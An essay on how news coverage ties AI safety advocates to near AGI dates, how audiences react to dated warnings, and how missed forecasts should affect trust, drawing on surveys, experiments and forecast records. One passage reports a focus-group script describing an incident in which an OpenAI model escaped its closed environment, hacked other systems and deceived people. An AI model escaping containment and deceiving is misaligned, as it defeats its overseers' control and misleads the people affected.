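These averages don't show what readers think of advocates, because readers form their picture from the few articles in which advocates appear. Those articles could be full of near dates even if coverage as a whole were calm. Activists appeared in only eight of Vicsek's articles (3.8%), but seven of the eight focused mainly on drawbacks. In the Spanish newspapers, charities and campaign groups supplied just 3.8% of the voices on AI risk, compared with 21.5% for business. Neither figure counts all advocates, since those who work at universities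 or companies would fall into other categories.

A news outlet's political leaning may affect how often its readers see the warnings. In the 27-country study, existential risk came up in 9.1% of articles from right-biased outlets and 6.8% of those from left-biased ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a six-country study by the same researchers, looks more closely at American outlets. It reports that when right-biased outlets covered failures of AI safety, they concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-biased outlets wrote more about unreliable systems, such as ChatGPT's easily broken guardrails. A conservative reader might therefore associate AI safety with extinction more strongly than a liberal one, though neither study recorded when extinction was predicted to happen.

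### Inevitable, long-term and soon

Coverage can make AGI sound close without giving a year. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that all three papers presented AI's impact as unavoidable and its course as uncertain, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. Comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change were common. Magalhães thinks journalists served the big technology companies by making AI seem inevitable, and should have given more space to people who want to resist it. Readers who hear that nothing can stop AI may also assume it is coming soon, even though something inevitable can still be 50 years away.

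A Swedish study comes closest to showing advocates and near dates together in news coverage. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion articles about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. It classified 31 as mainly about short-term risk, 11 as about long-term risk and 32 as not about risk. No politician, campaign group or computer scientist wrote any of the 11. Four came from mathematics, more than from any other academic discipline, and one person wrote all four.

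"Long-term" here meant hypothetical or existential, whatever the date. One of the 11 articles argued that ChatGPT was only a small step from AGI and therefore a major existential risk. Six of the long-term articles were in a group that the researchers labelled "risk" and described as mostly arguing that AI was developing too fast and could easily lead to AGI. Several articles in the "long-term" column therefore seem to have said that AGI was close, so the column is not evidence that Swedish advocates were talking about the distant future.

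These were opinion articles, so the writers made the connection themselves, which is some evidence against blaming reporters for all of it. This also fits the invented example, because a Swedish reader who came across four warnings from mathematicians would have been reading the same mathematician each time.

### What reporters say about their choices

Reporters openly explain why alarming stories get written. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told Weiss-Blatt that it "in no way surprises me that the negative scenario gets more clicks". He also gave a better reason, that reporting a danger can hold somebody accountable in a way that congratulating a company can't. Steve Rose of The Guardian said his article on the worst AI scenarios had five times as many readers as the one on the best. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica thought decades of films had primed people to expect AI to take over the world.

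Freethink also describes an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, which found that only 13% were about positive uses of AI. The headlines tended to be about "impending dangers", but that phrase could refer to dangers such as fraud, so it isn't evidence that the coverage predicted AGI.

None of this explains why readers would associate advocates with a year, because frightening headlines attract readers well enough without one. The headline on Rose's article quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second, but gave no date. Weiss-Blatt's other examples of popular stories include a Financial Times essay on slowing the race to "God-like AI", whose title also had no date.

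A little evidence suggests that the press prefers earlier dates when it has a choice. In the survey that AI Impacts examined, the forecasts for tasks were much earlier than those for occupations and got far more coverage. The attention that *AI 2027* got for its title also suggests this preference. But the survey forecasts came from AI researchers, many of whom aren't advocates.

Time pressure probably matters as well. The journalist Timothy B. Lee has written that shallow or sensational technology stories take fewer resources to produce and often attract more readers. A reporter can write that an advocate thinks superintelligence is imminent without asking when the advocate expects AGI or whether their argument depends on that date.

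### The study nobody seems to have done

No published study appears to have measured whether news stories link advocates to arrival dates more often than the advocates' own views justify. Watters's *Expecting AGI* comes closest. It analyses how American national newspapers present AGI as urgent and inevitable, but it concerns expectations of the technology, and advocates are only some of the people who voice them. Anthis and colleagues analysed a very large collection of texts, but they couldn't have detected the link because they removed all numbers before running their model, which would have included years such as "2027".

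The missing study would have to draw its list of advocates from outside the news, because a list taken from newspaper articles would leave out the people whom reporters ignore. Researchers could take a few hundred names from public statements and the staff of safety organisations, then record what each person had said about timelines in their own writing.

They would then collect every article that mentioned anyone on the list over several years, including the months after GPT-5 disappointed people and after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. For each mention, two coders who didn't know the advocate's real view would choose one of these:

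- The advocate gives a date in a quotation.
- The reporter attributes a date, or a word like "imminent", to the advocate without quoting one.
- Somebody else in the article gives a date.
- The article contains no date.

They should also note what the date is for, since some dates, like Paul Christiano's, are for a risk and not for AGI.

Comparing the coding with the advocates' own writing would separate two problems that need different remedies. If reporters often attribute near dates to people who never gave them, advocates can ask for corrections. If the quotations are accurate but come mostly from the few advocates with the nearest dates, as in the invented example, no single article contains an error to correct, and editors would have to quote a wider range of people. If the advocates who give near dates appear no more often than their numbers warrant, over-quotation isn't the explanation.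 The researchers would need to count people as well as quotations, because 14 quotations from four people are evidence about only four people.

Content analysis can't show what readers believe, so the last step would be an experiment. Researchers could give randomly chosen groups the same set of articles with different mixtures of quotations, and ask them to estimate what share of AI safety advocates expect AGI within five years. They should also ask people who hardly follow AI news. If their estimates are just as high, they probably got the idea from films, company leaders or the advocates themselves.

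## What hearing a near date does to an audience

One reason to publish a near date is that a close danger might move people more than a distant one. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 American adults in March 2024, using the threat AI poses to jobs. Shorter timelines didn't make people demand more help for workers, although Menon and Zhang had expected them to, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*.

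### 2026, 2030 or 2060

Menon and Zhang randomly divided participants into four groups. Three read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to threaten a wide range of jobs, including those of software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One of these groups read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. The control group got no date. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, said how worried they were about job loss, and gave their views on policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

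Menon's university, UC Merced, has published two accounts of the results, one of which is confusing. *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but later reports that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry.

According to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's paper, available in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date, they found more concern than in the control group, a rise the university describes as modest. Support for the policies didn't change.

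The results don't establish that the 2060 text worried people more than the 2026 text did. Suppose each of the four groups had 610 people, and half of the control group was worried. Another group would then have to differ from the control group by almost six percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. If the 2060 text raised worry by seven points and the other two texts raised it by five, only the 2060 result would be significant, even though a two-point gap between dates could easily be chance. Combining the three groups lowers the threshold to less than five points, so their average rise of nearly six would also be significant. These invented numbers reproduce the whole pattern of results without the date making any real difference.

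The study was large enough to rule out a big advantage for near dates. If a date of 2026 had worried ten percentage points more people than a date of 2060, Menon and Zhang would very probably have detected the difference.

We can learn less about the effect of dates from the policy results, because Zhang had already found that warnings about automation do little to change policy views. In three of her earlier experiments, reported by the Berkman Klein Center (2019), raising awareness of automation did not increase support for preparing workers or reduce opposition to globalisation. If a warning about automation doesn't change people's views on retraining, we shouldn't expect adding a date to the warning to change them.

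### Why a close danger might not feel close

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people tend to picture a distant event in general terms and a close one in detail. Someone who expects automation in 2060 may think about the future of work, while someone who expects it in 2026 may think about next year's rent. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect stronger reactions to near dates.

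Menon and Zhang suggested that readers may have found the 2060 forecast easier to believe. This could cancel out the effect the theory predicts. Suppose readers thought the 2026 forecast had a one-in-ten chance of being right and the 2060 forecast a one-in-two chance. For the two forecasts to worry them equally, losing their jobs in two years would have to trouble them five times as much as losing them in 36 years.

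If Menon and Zhang's explanation is right, readers found the experts who predicted 2026 much less believable but were just as worried as everyone else, so the worry question couldn't detect the damage to the experts' credibility. They didn't measure credibility, though, so their explanation is a guess. Readers may instead have believed all three dates equally and paid little attention to any of them.

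The study was about unemployment, and an advocate warning of extinction may get a different reaction. It also took place in early 2024, when "2026" would have been much harder to believe than a date two years away might be now. Still, it undermines the assumption that advocates who give near dates at least create urgency, even if they risk their credibility.

### Stories about extinction

The best experiments on extinction warnings didn't vary the predicted date. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the complaint of critics like Emily Bender that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Its three experiments, run between February and June 2024, included 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States.

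In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

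Reading a few headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and 0.25 in June, a small but fairly reliable effect. The June experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but that rise was not statistically significant after a correction for the many tests Hoes and Gilardi ran.

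They found no consistent sign that concern about present harms fell. In February it rose slightly. The most worrying result came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, though the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. The June experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a small, insignificant change in the opposite direction.

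This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It doesn't address AI Now's complaint about money and political attention, because a legislature has limited time and a newspaper has limited space, even if each legislator can worry about both kinds of risk.

Participants also thought AI was less likely to cause a catastrophe than to cause present harms, whichever headlines they read. A later and larger YouGov poll, which surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic in November and December 2025, found a similar order of concerns. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* reports that 64% feared job losses, 52% feared misinformation, and 27%, the smallest share, feared rogue AI destroying civilisation. An advocate who opens with extinction is therefore starting with the least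 common of these fears, though more than a quarter of respondents share it.

A longer argument can move people who came to hear it. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physics teacher there who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance, with no deadline, that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

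Most people didn't change their answers, and the average rose by only about six points, although the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The change was largest among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

Soares was studying the effect of his own talk without a control group, and people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree. The audience was also unusual, since 93% already thought reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Still, the talk's central claim was conditional, like the one Soares made to Yascha Mounk, and the survey question didn't mention a year. People could apparently come to see the danger as more likely without first deciding when it would arrive.

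### When the audience knows the field

Experts might react differently to a near date, since they can judge the reasoning behind it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk, gave them a short text chosen at random, and then asked again. The four texts were:

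- an excerpt from Stuart Russell on the difficulty of getting AI to pursue the right goals
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning that is mostly about other technologies
- part of *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes dramatic progress in the near future
- a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the comparison.

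The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but Field found no significant differences between the texts, including between the near-future scenario and an ordinary news story.

We shouldn't read much into this, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With two groups of that size, average final answers on a five-point scale would have to differ by about 0.7 points to be statistically significant. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading makes smaller effects somewhat easier to detect, but the study could still have missed a moderate one. The texts also differed in much more than their dates. Experts found Russell's the most plausible and convincing, which could be because he avoided a near date, because he wrote a leading textbook on AI, or because his argument was better.

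In the written comments, one reader compared the forecast of rapid improvement to Ray Kurzweil's habit of extending trends in computing power until computers match the brain. Another complained that the author "extrapolate[d] naively from a graph" and that trends can't predict the future. Neither comment addresses whether a superintelligent AI would be dangerous. Holly Elmore had warned about this quibbling. Field published only a selection of the comments, so they show that some experts react this way but not how many.

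Before they read anything, 42% of the experts agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Many of them would reject the premise of an argument that starts from imminent AGI. One expert said the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that the people warning about it are talking only about language models. David Krueger has made almost the same complaint.

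### What people already expected

How surprising a near date sounds depends on what the listener already expected. In Sweden in 2024, most people expected the technology never to arrive. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society*, asked a random sample of adults whether AI would ever do all types of jobs as well as humans, and whether it would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. Those who said yes then chose the period in which they expected it to happen. A total of 1,026 people took part, about a quarter of those invited.

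| When Swedes expected it | AI does all jobs as well as humans | Uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| In 6–10 years | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| In 11–20 years | 9.8% | 13.7% |
| In more than 20 years | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Never | 71.6% | 66.1% |

Among the minority who thought AI would eventually do every job, nearly half expected it within ten years. So the main disagreement was about whether it would happen at all. An advocate who moved a forecast from 2028 to 2045 would still have been predicting something that seven in ten Swedes thought impossible.

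The wording probably made people more sceptical. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same odds for the automation of every occupation only by 2116. The Swedish answers aren't fully consistent either. More people expected an uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI to do all jobs, although a superintelligence ought to be able to do most of them. Perhaps many respondents had never thought about either question before the survey.

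Americans in 2026 seem much more ready to expect dramatic progress soon. In August, Morning Consult asked 10,980 of them what AI would be able to do and when, and Anthropic asked its own staff similar questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 39% of the public and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. When Morning Consult asked again in September, the month Jacob Coxon resigned, the public figure had risen to 44%, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The second survey included more than 7,600 people, so the increase is too large to attribute to chance.

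A Nobel-level discovery is a much lower bar than AI doing every job, so the difference between the Swedish and American results doesn't measure how opinion has changed. But the American results do mean that a forecast of very powerful AI by 2030 would no longer seem bizarre to most of an American audience. Some would still reject any date. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that between 19% and 40% of the American public, depending on the task, thought AI would never be able to do it. At Anthropic, no more than 2% thought so.

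Anthropic's staff and the public mostly agreed about AI's current abilities. About a quarter of each group thought it could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expected it to do this on its own by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Staff have a financial interest in rapid progress, and people who expect it are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, so their confidence isn't proof that they are right. Their confidence does help explain how advocates who spend their days among AI researchers could misjudge how a near date sounds to other people.

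The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern in spring 2026, when it asked about AI's ability to complete long software tasks with 80% reliability. The public, the experts and the superforecasters all expected AI to handle tasks of three to four hours by the end of the year. For eight-hour tasks, the median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts, but 2037 among the public. Showing people what AI can do today may therefore not persuade them of a near date, because they can accept the demonstration and still expect slow progress.

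### Worry about the danger and trust in the speaker

Someone can become more worried about AI while losing respect for the person who warned them. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants about AI after showing them headlines, but didn't ask whether the people in the headlines seemed honest or competent. Kestin and Soares didn't ask the Harvard audience what it thought of Soares. Field asked whether the text was convincing, but didn't ask about its author.

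These experiments therefore don't show whether an advocate gains or loses trust by naming 2028. The effect probably differs between listeners. A person who thinks AGI is impossible may consider the advocate a crank, while one who already expects it by 2030 may trust the advocate more for agreeing with them. In an audience with equal numbers of each, average trust might not change even if the date changed almost everyone's opinion of the speaker. Researchers would have to ask people when they expected AGI before giving them the date, then ask separately about the speaker's honesty and competence. They would also have to question the same people again after the date had passed.

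Focus groups from summer 2026 suggest that listeners judge a warning partly by who gives it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

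In August, the researchers replaced the three men with an account of something that had already happened, the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The message became more persuasive, and catastrophes that the July groups had dismissed as conjecture now seemed plausible. The incident may not explain all of the change, because Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, and with only a few focus groups, different reactions could come from different people.

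The researchers did not test a date in either script. Even in July, when talk of catastrophe had little effect, participants supported all six policies the researchers asked about, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

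## What missed dates do to trust

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem. He argued that companies kept releasing new systems without catastrophe, and people were starting to discount the warnings. Researchers who study warnings call this a false-alarm effect: people respond less to warnings after earlier ones prove false. Roose is right only if some predictions failed and people held the failures against those who made them.

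### The search for a failed prediction

A month later, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum looked for the failed predictions. The writer already thought the accusation was weak, but made a real attempt to support it. None of the accusations the writer collected cited a failed prediction. The writer then asked on Twitter for any specific forecast of AI catastrophe that had proved false. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and no reply met the writer's admittedly high bar.

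Some of the replies were about proposed rules. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, had treated models trained with as few as 10^23 computing operations as a potential existential risk and recommended outside audits for them. Meta had already released a model above that threshold, and nothing terrible happened. The author thought the threshold was a mistake that made advocates look alarmist, but recommending an audit of a model doesn't mean predicting that it will kill people.

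Others named Eliezer Yudkowsky. He refuses to give dates, so nobody can say he missed one, though people may reasonably suspect him of predicting a disaster that he can postpone forever. The author accepted a ten-year deadline for the movement as a whole, agreeing that it would be fair to say advocates cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't appeared by early 2035.

Some dates have passed since then, including the one Dario Amodei gave for AI writing 90% of code. An older, better-known miss dates from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiology would disappear as a profession within five years because computers would read scans better than any human. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reports projections that the number of radiologists will grow by about 26% over the coming decades. Hinton now says that cheaper readings led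 hospitals to do more scans. He also admits that his idea of the job came from one former student, who didn't much like people and only interpreted scans.

Townhall argued that if Hinton could be this wrong, politicians and activists who want bans and heavy-handed rules deserve even less confidence. But Hinton's prediction was about jobs, and he made it years before he became known for warning about extinction. It's a small example of what Helen Toner feared would happen, that people who never made a forecast would lose credibility because of somebody else's.

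Other statements are too vague to be proved wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, saying that humanity has "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. It is hard to imagine what would settle this, since in 2028 a supporter could say that humanity had made its choice by building the next model, and a critic could say that people were still deciding.

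### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to check. Todd found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress, that the public had also underestimated it by a lot, and that company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Someone who expected what the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

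| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open maths problem around 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI completes three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | Most of a forecasting panel | April 2026 |
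| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a hard maths test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| The largest AI company earns $38 billion, annualised, in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | Anthropic was earning around $65 billion |

Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he has published his own misses, such as giving a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open maths problem by the end of 2027. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may turn out too high.

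Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. The same forecasters expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, where AI reached 72.6%, and their forecast for a test of hacking was 20 points too low.

The sceptics' record is no better. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. Piper (2025), in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, reviewed predictions for 2025 and was struck by how badly people had done when they reasoned from their feelings about AI. Because they disliked it, they assumed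 it must be incompetent or useless.

*AI 2027* has held up well. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in August that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace from April 2025 onwards, the events that the scenario puts at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and spring 2029. They were assessing their own forecast, but the revenue figures are public and consistent with their estimate.

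The advocates' forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly not failed, and anyone who wants to penalise bad forecasters should start with people who expected slow progress. This record doesn't test the forecasts of disaster, because predictions of an AI takeover either set dates that haven't passed or gave only a probability.

### How the *AI 2027* dates moved

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed often enough that someone who checks once a year could think they were guesses. AI Futures Project published a history of the two main authors' median dates for AGI, some reconstructed from old comments.

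| When they gave it | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved both medians about a year and a half earlier, Kokotajlo's to mid-2029 and Lifland's to mid-2033. By November, Lifland and colleagues were giving AI of this kind a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

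The wait Kokotajlo predicts has changed over time, whereas a doomsday prophet's date tends to stay the same distance away. In November 2020 he thought there was about a 50% chance of passing the point of no return within ten years, and by January 2025 his median for AGI was about two and a half years away. That wait grew from a little over three years in April 2025 to almost five in January 2026, then shrank again. Other forecasters also moved their dates back and forth. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls that by late 2025 people's forecasts were further out than they had been before the first reasoning models.

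We should expect an honest forecaster to revise in both directions, because someone who knows that their next revision will be towards an earlier date should make it now. In November 2026, the blogger thezvi accused forecasters of breaking this rule. He thought many of their changes were overdue, and asked whether they had needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own pace. He also thought some people were now overreacting, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

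News outlets reported the delay as a new date for the apocalypse. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that a "doom timeline" had slipped by about three years and that superintelligence was now expected in 2034. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described Kokotajlo as a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking when humanity would end. Inc. said in its headline that he had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027, although the killing in the scenario happens in 2030.

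AI Futures Project complained that The Independent and other papers had also mistaken the dates on its website for Kokotajlo's. The site was showing results from Lifland's settings, as noted in the top left corner. The project has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

Headlines also presented the move back to nearer dates as a reversal. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, said in its headline that the former OpenAI researcher had changed his position. The article was careful to say that METR's estimate of how much AI had contributed to the speed-up was a guess. A week later, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), in Defense One, said that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

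Someone who saw only the headlines would know that the forecasters changed their minds in January and again in November, but not why, and could take this as honesty or as incompetence. At least one reader took the delay well. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a column in the Japanese trade press, admitted that *AI 2027* had at first seemed close to fortune-telling. He called the later dates more realistic, liked how openly the new model showed its uncertainty, and recommended it as material for a thought experiment. Alex Wennerberg, writing the day after the November update, complained about the forecasters' calm tone and didn't mention their earlier dates. Two readers can't represent the public, and nobody seems to have measured how these revisions affected trust.

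### Tornadoes, road salt and climate deadlines

Weather forecasters have issued far more warnings than AI safety advocates, so researchers can measure what happens after false ones. Roughly three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the share varies across the country. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from similar tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places where the share was high and places where it was low.

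Simmons and Sutter found 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries where the false-alarm share was one standard deviation higher. This is probably because people who had sat through more false alarms were slower to take shelter, though they observed casualties, not behaviour. Places with more false alarms could also differ in ways their model missed. Still, the result is evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths, which earlier researchers had found little sign of.

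A 2015 study by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn bears more directly on trust. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but a freeze on untreated roads brought a large penalty. Each participant had a temperature forecast and advice from a computer system, and the researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. People with the most false alarms followed the advice less and made worse decisions, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of a freeze did more to improve both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

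A good adviser in this game will often seem to be wrong. If salting costs a sixth as much as the penalty, it is worth salting whenever the chance of a freeze is above 17%. When the chance is 20%, advice to salt is correct but will look like a false alarm four times out of five. Participants can see that the advice was sensible if they know the probability, but otherwise the adviser just seems to keep getting it wrong.

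Climate forecasts are more like AI forecasts, because they concern global disasters and people attach years to them. For a study published in 2021, David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 dated predictions of climate catastrophe going back to 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of them (61%) had expired, and none of those had come true. About 43% of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty about the date. The catastrophe was 22 years away on average in the 11 predictions from before 2000, and 21 years away in the 68 later ones. The forecasters were mostly different people, but someone who didn't keep track of names would have heard for half a century that catastrophe was about two decades away.

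Rode and Fischbeck worried that failed predictions make people less willing to listen to climate science. That is plausible, but their study shows only that a movement can accumulate failed predictions. They counted predictions and didn't measure anyone's trust.

These results need some care when applied to AI. Someone in Oklahoma may hear dozens of tornado warnings, and LeClerc and Joslyn's participants got feedback after each decision. A person who hears that AGI may arrive by 2027 gets one result, perhaps years later, and may have forgotten who made the prediction. The result is also harder to judge. Everyone can agree on whether a tornado touched down, but people already disagree about whether AGI has to be able to do every job, and no single night will make it clear that AGI hasn't arrived. So advocates probably won't suffer the steady erosion that Simmons and Sutter found. They are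 more exposed to one famous miss, especially if critics get to decide what counted as the prediction.

### What one miss should cost

A missed prediction should reduce trust more when the forecaster sounded more confident. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be well calibrated or an alarmist. If the forecaster is well calibrated, events happen as often as the forecaster says. If the forecaster is an alarmist, the events in the warnings have only a 2% chance of happening.

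A listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be sound or an alarmist. The forecaster gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and it doesn't arrive. That would happen to 80 out of 100 sound forecasters and 98 out of 100 alarmists, so the chance that this forecaster is sound is now 80 out of 178, or about 45%. The listener started at 50%, so the missed date should hardly change their trust.

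Now suppose the listener heard "90%". Only 10 of the 100 sound forecasters would miss, along with the same 98 alarmists, so sound forecasters would make up 10 of the 108 who missed, or about 9%.

| Chance the audience heard | Chance the forecaster is sound, after a miss |
|---|---|
| 20% | 45% |
| 27% | 43% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |

In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance that AI would match top experts by the end of 2028. If he had stuck to that forecast and AI had not reached that level by then, listeners who knew the number would have had little reason to trust him less. But those who knew only the title *AI 2027*, and took it for a confident prediction, would have had good reason to stop listening.

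About 11 misses at 20% would damage trust as much as one miss at 90%, provided that each was a separate test. A hit at 20% raises trust much more than a miss at 20% lowers it. If AGI arrived by the end of 2027, trust in the forecaster who gave it 20% would rise from 50% to 91%, because alarmists would rarely be right.

The result doesn't depend much on the 2%. If the alarmist's events had a 10% chance, the two answers would be 47% and 10%. Assuming only two kinds of forecaster is a larger simplification. Real listeners also know who employs the person and what else they got right, and many will never do a calculation like this. The calculation describes how much a miss ought to count, which we can compare with how much critics say it counts.

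The November 2026 forecast, that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, is riskier than *AI 2027* was. If "likely" means 60%, a miss should cut a listener's trust from 50% to 29%. If companies or governments deliberately slow AI down, 2027 won't test the forecast, but few headlines will include that condition.

### Right about direction, wrong about speed

A forecast can miss its date and still be mostly right. Williams, a sceptic about imminent superintelligence, makes this point about the people he affectionately calls crazy, who he says believe that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world shortly after arriving. He finds that the best sceptical arguments count only against the speed and scale of these changes. Automation may come more slowly, superintelligence may be less powerful, and society may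 take longer to change, but the direction of change would be the same.

On this view, a listener should judge the two parts of the prediction separately. Hinton was right that AI would learn to read scans, and he counts about a hundred federally approved systems that do it. He was wrong about how soon this would happen and how it would affect radiologists. Someone who took him seriously in 2016 would have been wise to invest in the software, but wrong to stop training radiologists.

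In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks people who predicted that AI would improve very quickly have clearly been correct. He doesn't think the same of the prediction that it would transform the world, and asks where the growth and the job losses are. Todd agrees that there have been no large effects on either so far, though he and most other forecasters hadn't expected any by now. Hanania's question is still worth asking advocates.

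Advocates could abuse Williams's distinction, because people can defend almost any missed date by saying they were right about the direction, and they can repeat this after every miss. The defence is worth something only if the direction could have been wrong, as it could have been here. Many people expected AI progress to stall in 2025, and if it had, the advocates would have been wrong about the direction as well as the date.

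Speed also matters a great deal to anyone who has to act. An official who spends heavily on emergency security in 2027 will take little comfort in learning in 2035 that the forecast was right about the direction but wrong about the speed. Williams doesn't treat his scepticism as a reason to relax, because he thinks none of the arguments against the faster view is conclusive and that this should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

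### A century of predicted apocalypses

Some people distrust warnings about AI because of the catastrophes that others predicted long before it. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* argues that popular fear of technology destroying civilisation began after the First World War, when nearly every pundit in the West worried about ever more powerful weapons. People later feared nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and now they fear AI. Civilisation has survived so far, so such apocalypses seem to be predicted much more often than they happen. The article grants that the reasoning behind each prediction should be evaluated separately, but says that so many similar fears suggest a common pattern.

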